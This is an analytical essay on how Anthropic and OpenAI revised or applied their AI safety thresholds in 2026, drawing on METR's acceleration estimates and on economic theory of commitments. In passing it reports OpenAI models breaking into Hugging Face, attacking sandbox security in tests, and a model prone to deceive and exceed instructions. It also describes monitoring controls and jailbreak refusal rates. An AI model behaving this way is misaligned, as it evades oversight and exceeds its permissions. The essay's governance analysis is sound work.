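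Suppose also that the reviewers are honest and never make a mistake. They loosen 40 thresholds and tighten 10, although the original errors were evenly split between too strict and too lax. Of the 50 thresholds that nobody has reviewed, 10 are too strict and 40 are too lax. The thresholds were about right on average before the revisions and are now too lax.

Each revision was an improvement on its own, and there are fewer errors of both kinds than before, so this doesn't show that the reviews were a mistake. But strict thresholds may have been reducing the risk from lax ones. If an overly strict cyberattack threshold makes a developer protect its model weights, that protection also makes an overly lax biological-weapons threshold less dangerous. When the developer loosens the cyberattack threshold, it loses that protection, and nobody has reviewed the biological-weapons threshold because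 it hasn't held up anyone's work.

The example also shows that honest reviewers could produce a record in which 80% of revisions were loosenings, so such a record isn't evidence of bad faith. But the reviewers' honesty doesn't make the remaining thresholds safe. Real reviewers make mistakes, and one who begins with a complaint that a rule is blocking a release will probably look harder for signs that the rule is too strict. The remedy is to review thresholds that have not yet restricted anyone. Anthropic's March 2025 promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards was a partial remedy, because reaching one threshold would lead to a review of the others.

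### Three wordings of the automated-research threshold

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, as its models approached that threshold. The revisions changed how the company decides whether it has reached the threshold, but hardly changed the general description. That description covers AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large and excellent research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, which speed it up further. For now, it looks only at AI research, because it finds that field easier to assess than energy, robotics or weapons development.

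The working test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (effective 24 February 2026) was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Version 3.1 (effective 2 April) replaced this with two separate ways of reaching the threshold, by full automation or by acceleration. Version 3.4 (effective 8 July) kept both but made acceleration harder to establish.

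| Part of the test | Version 3.0, 24 February | Version 3.1, 2 April | Version 3.4, 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | No separate test | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Same |
| Acceleration | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress | Same |
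| Compared with | AI progress in 2018–2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help | That rate, and also the fastest rate it has seen without significant AI help over at least three model generations |
| Cause | The model itself | Plausibly due in substantial part to automated research or engineering | Same |
| Outlook | No condition | The trend could lead to even greater acceleration | The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

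Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifying but acknowledged that some of the changes to this threshold were substantive. Adding the full-automation test tightened the rule by creating another way to cross the threshold. Replacing a historical comparison with a hypothetical one could tighten or loosen it. If progress without AI help would have slowed by now, doubling that rate is easier than doubling the historical one, so the rule is tighter; it is looser if progress would have sped up.

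The July revision loosened the threshold. Any acceleration that satisfies the July wording also satisfies the April wording, but the reverse isn't true. Progress now has to be twice as fast as two different rates, and further acceleration has to seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Anthropic revised the wording in July after considering a case in which AI progress was steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. For example, a capability score might once have risen by 10 points a year without AI help. If other sources of progress then weakened, researchers working alone might raise it by only 5 points a year, while AI help kept the increase at 10. This would meet the threshold under the April wording, because progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than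 before. Anthropic argued that the trend in such a case might well continue at the same pace, and that the threshold is meant to detect a dramatic take-off.

That is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose. If models improve no faster than before, the people building safeguards have as much time as before. But in the imagined case AI already accounts for half of all progress, and only a slowdown elsewhere hides its effect. If the slowdown ended, the acceleration would show up quickly, and Anthropic would have lost the warning the April wording gave it.

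The stated reason is also an argument about what the threshold should mean, not a new finding about any model. Anthropic attributed the change to issues that had come up in discussion, but it could have had that discussion before April. The new wording took effect one week before 15 July, the last day covered by the August risk report, and the same version of the policy introduced such coverage dates. This timing looks bad, but it probably didn't decide the result. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold because it did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. On that reasoning, it would not have met the April wording either.

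### What it means to double the rate of progress

Doubling the rate of AI progress has a large effect because progress compounds. In a footnote, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which a company trains with three times as much computing power as the year before and improves its methods so that each unit of computing does three times as much. Together, these gains produce a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one, which produces an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

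If one year's effective scaleup is S, the rate relative to normal is therefore log S ÷ log 9. A scaleup of 81 gives a rate of 2, and a scaleup of 27 gives 1.5.

By the same numbers, helping researchers go faster has a limited effect on the total. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which a company improves its methods, but the company's computing power grows as before. In a year, methods improve ninefold and computing power grows threefold, for a total scaleup of 27. The overall rate rises by only half. To reach 81 with the same growth in computing power, methods would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one.

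Researchers' productivity is an even less direct measure, since better methods also depend on how many experiments the company can run. In the footnote, Anthropic warns that doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Figures from 2026 support this. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output in every economic model he tried. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

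Anthropic employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure, which came from interviews and informal Slack polls, was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. These reports would put Anthropic far past its threshold if the threshold concerned productivity, but the best outside estimate for the rate of progress is still close to two.

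### Just under two in August

In its August risk report, published on the 14th, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with what METR had read in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

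METR published these comparisons in November, in the same review in which it called a crossing by mid-July plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR had also reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of that review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report much as the updated version anticipated.

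In the policy's example, a rate of 1.97 would mean a scaleup of about 76, compared with 81 for a full doubling. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish between these. The more important question is how a developer should decide when its best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. It could hardly have done so with an estimate just below two. In 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that a model needed them. The number in the threshold is still two, but under the 2026 policy Anthropic only has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold. This change affected the August result more than the July rewording did.

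One argument for the looser standard is that measurements of this kind are so uncertain that a strict rule would apply very early. METR's main estimate, from a later study, had a 95% confidence interval whose upper end was about one and a half times the central figure. With that much uncertainty, a developer could rule out a doubling only if its central estimate were below about 1.4. A company might reasonably want stronger grounds before declaring that recursive self-improvement has begun. But the public still needed to know how close the estimate was. Readers of the public report were told only that Anthropic was below two, while the company privately thought it might already be above.

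### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For the later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, rather than only reading a report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

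METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models and looked for a change of slope. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and it made the claim only for well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check.

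The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding the company's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is evidence about the measurement method, and it means that outsiders with access only to released models may miss an acceleration inside a company.

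Other choices of method lower the figure. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations for this lower result. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

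METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. Its best guess was about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Staff said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, and that little research was fully autonomous. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed data.

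uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, includes METR's list of ways in which it could be wrong. The figure might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated improvements in real use.

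Outsiders can't settle these questions themselves. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would worsen the risks that worried METR.

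He may be right, but the redactions also affect any future revision. If Anthropic changes this threshold again and cites evidence about its rate of progress, most readers will not be able to tell whether the evidence supports the change. They will have to trust Anthropic or a reviewer that has seen the data. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

### Whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress

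In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The measured rate of 1.9 and METR's overall judgment of about two clearly support her view.

METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own past, but the July wording also requires a comparison with what progress would be now without AI. As a rough calculation, suppose the old rate was 1 and the current rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, other causes added 0.18, so the current rate without AI would be 1.18. The actual rate is about 1.6 times that, well short of double. On these figures, the comparison with the past, which Anthropic added in July, is easier to satisfy than the comparison with progress without AI, which it adopted in April.

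This calculation depends on METR's 80%, which is a guess. It also assumes that AI did not help with research before October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research then, the rate without it would be lower and the ratio higher. METR found that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. The evidence is strong that Anthropic sped up considerably and that AI was the main reason, but it is weaker on whether the company met every part of its own test.

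The word "expect" may matter more than any of this, because under the wording in force since April, Anthropic can cross the threshold by expecting double the rate of progress, before it observes it. METR's failure to find a bottleneck, together with the recent rise in growth, makes such an expectation fairly easy to defend. However, the company has not specified in the policy how far ahead it must look or how sure it must be. Two people who agree about all the measurements could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because one expects the trend to continue and the other doesn't.

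An expectation clause makes sense for a threshold meant to give early warning, since a company that waits for a full year of doubled progress would learn of it a year late. But the clause makes the decision depend on the company's own forecast. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy. To be useful, that analysis would have to contain the company's forecast as well as its conclusion.

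### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, but it is harder to tell whether this revision made the threshold stricter or looser. Anthropic explained only that the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about. The earlier version, used in both the February and April policies, covered AI that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

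The current version covers AI that can take the place of scarce human expertise. The model must enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and says the weapon's consequences must be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. As an example of the "otherwise" case, it gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

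The requirement on the model's help is now looser. A model that saved an expert team months of work would have helped it significantly but might not replace the missing specialist. The requirement on harm is tighter, because a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 now counts and previously did not. The 2023 comparison also tightens the threshold, or at least protects against loosening it later. Without that comparison, Anthropic could argue that a new model added little because the team could already get much of the same help from last year's models.

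Neither wording is stricter in every case, so this revision belongs with those whose old and new thresholds can't be ranked by strictness. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't do the specialist's part, would cross the old threshold but not the new one. A model that completely replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as bad as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

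In practice, the looser part may take effect first, because AI systems usually become helpful to experts before they can replace them. Anthropic may have faced such a case on 9 June, two weeks after the rewording, when it published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the card, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

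Significant help would have met the old wording's requirement on the model's ability, but it is not enough under the new wording. Under the old wording, the verdict would then have depended on whether the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the model might still not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's argument about specialists is a sensible account of the threat, and self-interest does not easily explain the lower bar for harm. But the company did not publish the evidence that specialists are the main barrier, and it made the change shortly before it had to apply the threshold to a new model. It could have removed most of the doubt by assessing Mythos 5 under both wordings.

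## Thresholds reached before the response was settled

The revisions described so far replaced one written rule with another. A developer can also reach a threshold for which the response is still vague or unwritten. OpenAI had not settled its response to its highest cybersecurity threshold in August 2026, when it concluded that an unreleased model might have reached that threshold. It worked out most of the response over the next four weeks.

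### Why agreements leave gaps

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), studied a buyer and a seller who cannot describe every future situation precisely enough for a court to check, so they sign a simpler contract and settle the rest once they know what has happened. Developers face a harder version of this problem because they promise protections that nobody has built yet against models that don't exist. For example, OpenAI now relies on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When OpenAI first wrote its thresholds in 2023, it had not released a model trained to reason this way.

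A detailed response is also hard to negotiate. Research, security and product teams would all have to accept specific limits on their work, for a situation that might be years away. If the company leaves the response unspecified, the teams can agree on the threshold and postpone the argument over limits.

When a developer sets its response only after reaching a threshold, outsiders have no earlier requirement to compare it with, as they would if the developer had loosened an existing rule. When Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard in 2025, readers could see which attackers the standard no longer covered. Judging whether a first response is adequate takes much more technical knowledge. The developer is also writing under the commercial pressure that early commitments are meant to avoid. Its staff know which protections they can finish soon, and even an honest team may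 come to regard those as adequate.

In Hart and Moore's account, the buyer and the seller bargain over what the contract leaves out, and either can refuse a proposal. Hart's related work on ownership fits AI developers better. He argued that the owner of an asset decides how to use it in every situation the contract doesn't cover. A developer owns its model and has no counterparty that can refuse, so it makes these decisions alone. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including which remaining risks to accept. Leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse its decisions.

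A default rule that applies until someone writes the missing response can make up for some of this. If the default is to halt work, the developer has a strong reason to write the response early, and outsiders who can't judge the safeguards can at least ask whether work stopped. OpenAI's threshold had a default of this kind.

### What OpenAI had written about Critical models

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

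For such a model, OpenAI said only that it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It said nearly the same for Critical abilities in biology and in AI self-improvement.

The natural reading of this halt is that OpenAI should stop, write the standards, meet them and then resume, because it also requires safeguards while a Critical model is in development. Read literally, though, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the standards, so it could last only as long as it takes to finish a document. "Further development" surely includes more training of the model, but OpenAI did not say whether it also includes testing the model, using it for ordinary research or training its successor.

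OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and the framework's appendix of example safeguards covered only the High level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap the same month. It also quoted a sentence from the first version, of 2023, that asked for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not begin dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to, and criticised it for not explaining how anyone could establish this. OpenAI removed that sentence in 2025 without adding another test for Critical models.

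### Four weeks in August

After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nolan reported that several outside experts thought those models had reached the Critical level. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if they had not reached it, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought they had crossed it on a plain reading, but he thought this could be disputed. The first definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The second has no such condition, but it depends on what counts as a new strategy and a well-defended target, which OpenAI had not defined.

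OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, kept its High rating. The other was unreleased, and OpenAI evidently did not rate it Critical either, because it later called Astra the first model to receive that rating. Astra had no part in the breach, so OpenAI's later decision to rate it Critical does not confirm what the experts said in July.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI was introducing stricter security, had begun monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow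 development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework's instruction for a Critical model was to halt development.

OpenAI could answer that the instruction did not yet apply, because it had not established that Astra was Critical. It had been more cautious in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. If OpenAI had treated Astra the same way, the halt would have begun on 7 August. But the framework does not state that doubt alone triggers the halt. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, and OpenAI began adding those at once.

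On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new security requirements, but many other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI later tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach.

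The new requirements were far more specific than anything in the 2025 framework. OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and designed its network so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It applied these checks to training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it also tightened its practice below the Critical level.

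OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explained that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. The post also announced that Astra had reached Critical, the rating that calls for a halt. OpenAI had therefore resumed training Astra's successors four days before it announced that rating.

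### The evidence and the standard

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert tests, it took over a computer through a well-defended browser and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user full control. These results fit the first definition of Critical fairly well, although a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems.

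OpenAI then said that safeguards at this level had to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra for the kinds of attack in the threshold, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. This is the closest OpenAI came to publishing a Critical standard, but it sets no minimum test scores. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is only one of several protections, so 91.5% may be enough. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what refusal rate it required, so readers can't tell whether 85% would have delayed the release.

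OpenAI tested how its models behaved when given very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after the July breach, so it measures the failure the company already knew about, and a model that passes could still misbehave in some other way.

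OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same standard it requires for releasing a High model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected in 2025 that this phrase is largely uninformative, since sufficiently minimising the risk would be enough at any level of danger. OpenAI did ask for more protection in practice, but its written test for release was no stricter at Critical than at High.

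### Releasing the two Critical models

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, four weeks after it first concluded that the model might be Critical. It planned to give the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. For everyone else, OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. If a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a customer's software is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task simply stops.

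On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a second Critical model, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reports that OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws so that defenders can fix them. OpenAI researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. It also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many of the world's servers. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were new.

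Refusal can't be the main safeguard for a model meant to write such attacks, so the choice of customers matters much more than it did for Astra. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI accepts trusted access as a way to reduce risk, but it gives examples of measures, such as identity checks and limits on use, only for High models. According to CNA, the company planned to open GPT-6 Cyber within weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. The framework set no standard for how thoroughly OpenAI must vet customers before giving them a Critical model.

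The table compares OpenAI's steps with the 2025 text.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Compared with the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused only non-compliant work | Kept the duty to add safeguards during development; chose a partial pause on the spot |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week training pause, new security and monitoring rules, and a plan to change the framework | Added detailed rules, some of which also cover High models; the expected update was still to come |
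| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | Decided for itself that the new requirements were enough |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | Kept the definition and the general test for safeguards; supplied the missing standard in outline |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra with restricted cyber functions | Kept the requirement of safeguards before release, on its own judgment; decided the access limits for this model |
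| 5 November | Gave GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers | Extended a safeguard described for High models to a Critical one |

### Responsible tightening or a redefined halt

Defenders of OpenAI's conduct can point out that it did much more than its framework strictly required. OpenAI could have ended the halt by specifying a standard. Instead, it rebuilt its research environments and kept many workloads waiting until they complied. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying of the new requirements that staff could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes to get there". OpenAI started before it was sure that Astra was Critical. Its posts on Astra did not invoke the clause that lets it weaken safeguards when a competitor has done so.

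A total halt might also have done harm, because it would have delayed safety work. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards worked, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

Later, in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives the defence some support. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more inclined than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. A company that was only looking for ways around its safety rules would probably have released it.

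The critics' case rests on OpenAI's public statement in 2025 that it would "halt" development of a Critical model until it had written the standard. When it had a model that might be Critical, it let the projects that met new controls continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The order of events also favoured OpenAI, because it had put new requirements in place and restarted its largest run by the time it rated Astra Critical, so the rating itself did not stop any work.

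OpenAI also wrote the new requirements, decided that it had met them and chose when to resume. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* predicted in August that the real test would be whether the pause held up under commercial pressure with no referee. Jackson credits OpenAI for its caution but objects that a private company should not make such decisions alone. That objection applies even if every decision so far was right, because the public has no way to correct the next one if it is wrong.

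OpenAI's defenders have the better argument about protection, since Astra's safeguards were stronger than those on earlier models and some of the new controls required extra time and computing power. But the critics are more persuasive on whether OpenAI kept its promise. It did not halt Astra's development on 7 August, although its own practice in February suggests that serious doubt should have been enough to trigger the rule. It might have avoided a formal breach, since it had not yet rated the model Critical, but a reader of the 2025 framework would have expected more than a partial pause.

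To keep its promise, OpenAI could have stopped training Astra on 7 August, except for safety tests, and resumed when it published a Critical standard. It would have given up whatever training it continued in August, probably only a few weeks' worth. Outsiders would then have had a written standard before OpenAI announced that Astra met it, instead of learning the standard and the result on the same day.

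Much of this trouble came from OpenAI's failure to fill the gap earlier. It had almost sixteen months to do so between the 2025 framework and the August announcement, including six months after it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It had prepared better for biology, where, as it recalled in the August announcement, it outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level. OpenAI claimed to be applying the same principle to Astra, but it described its response the day after it decided the model might already have crossed the threshold.

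### The rewritten framework

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In its own post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, but gave no date. As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version.

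OpenAI has published material that a rewritten Preparedness Framework could include. The research list on its *Safety Systems* page contains guidelines for safety cases during training, a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, and accounts of how the company secures its training environments and monitors its models. On 18 November, OpenAI added an overview of its practice from training to deployment. As far as is publicly known, none of these has replaced the table of thresholds and responses in the 2025 framework. The similarly named Frontier Governance Framework is a separate document. OpenAI wrote it in May, three months before announcing the rewrite, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

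OpenAI therefore still seems to be working under the 2025 text, supplemented by its posts about Astra. Those posts deal mainly with cyberattacks. For biology and AI self-improvement, the published response to a Critical model is still to halt until OpenAI has specified a standard. One sign of Critical self-improvement is AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If OpenAI waits for that sign before it writes the standard, its models will already have been improving at that pace for months.

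## Moral hazard when revision is expected

OpenAI worked out most of its response to a Critical model after it already had one, and began releasing that model four weeks later. Staff at AI developers could conclude that reaching a threshold unprepared delays a company by a few weeks at most. A team that believes this has less reason to build safeguards early. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because others will bear part of the resulting harm.

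The same belief makes persuasion more valuable. If a company may relax a threshold once it becomes inconvenient, its staff may gain more from softening the threshold's wording, or from finding evidence that a model falls below it, than from another month of work on filters. Nobody has measured how strong either effect is at AI developers, but economists have studied similar problems for decades, and economic models help show when to expect them.

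### Time inconsistency

Sometimes the best rule to announce in advance is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes, even for someone whose aims have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. If the government announced that it would never build dams and levees there, people who believed it would live elsewhere. But people can see that once the houses are up, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

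Patents involve the same conflict. Once somebody has invented a new product, letting everyone copy it is most efficient. Few people would cancel existing patents to allow this, because future inventors would then expect no protection.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available, given what people have already done and that later decisions will be made the same way. Such a policy takes full account of the future but ignores the fact that people's earlier actions depended on what they expected the present decision to be. In a two-period model, the omitted term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on society's welfare. If either effect is zero, deciding case by case does no harm. For AI thresholds, this means that expected revision is a problem only if it changes how much developers prepare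 and their preparation affects society's welfare.

It also means that better managers would not solve the problem, because even a wise and public-spirited board, faced with a company that isn't ready, would ask what is best from that point on.

But a firm rule can allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) contrasts a flat refusal of flood relief with rules that set out beforehand how the response will vary. A developer that states in advance what evidence would justify lowering a requirement, and later lowers it on that evidence, is still following its rule.

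### The soft budget constraint

The economist János Kornai studied a related problem in socialist economies, where firms could keep losing money because the state covered their losses. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) argues that the more strongly a firm expects others to pay for its overspending, the softer its budget constraint is. Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, adds that single bailouts do not create a soft budget constraint, which develops once people have come to expect them. By the same reasoning, loosening one threshold need not weaken preparation, but it does if the people who build safeguards start to count on the next one being loosened too.

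*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why a bank may rescue a project it would not knowingly have started. In the model, a bank can't tell good projects, which finish in one period, from poor ones, which need two. Each period takes one unit of capital. Suppose a finished poor project is worth 1.5 units. No bank would knowingly start it, because it costs 2. But once the first unit has been spent, spending one more brings in 1.5, so the bank carries on. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and apply for loans. They would not apply if they expected the bank to stop, because they gain only from completed projects.

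Dividing capital among several banks can make the threat to stop believable. The original bank then has nothing left to lend in the second period, and a new bank can't observe how carefully the original one monitored the project. To attract the new bank, the original one has to give up part of the return, so it monitors less and the project is worth less. If the value falls below one unit, nobody refinances, because refinancing has become a worse deal even though the banks are no stricter than before. Dewatripont and Maskin also point out that a lender who cares about everyone's welfare would refinance more readily than one who wants only profit, because it also counts the entrepreneur's gain.

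A finished AI model resembles the half-completed project. By the time a developer runs its final tests, it has already paid for training, and a delay only postpones revenue. The closest parallel to safeguards is a variant of the economic model in which an entrepreneur's hidden effort determines how quickly the project finishes. In that variant, the threat of termination is enough to motivate the entrepreneur without a bonus.

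Hard constraints can discourage good projects that take longer. When highly profitable projects also need two periods, small banks may be unable to keep funding them, so capable entrepreneurs settle for quick, modestly profitable ones. A strict threshold could similarly push a developer towards safeguards it can finish in time instead of better ones that take years.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company is training a model that will reach a threshold, and it must decide now whether to prepare the safeguards. Preparing costs 40 and raises the chance of being ready from 0.3 to 0.9. If the company isn't ready, delaying the release costs it 100, while releasing anyway causes outsiders 80 in expected harm and costs the company nothing. The managers count only the company's costs, but whoever controls the rule, perhaps a regulator or a conscientious board, also counts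 the harm to outsiders.

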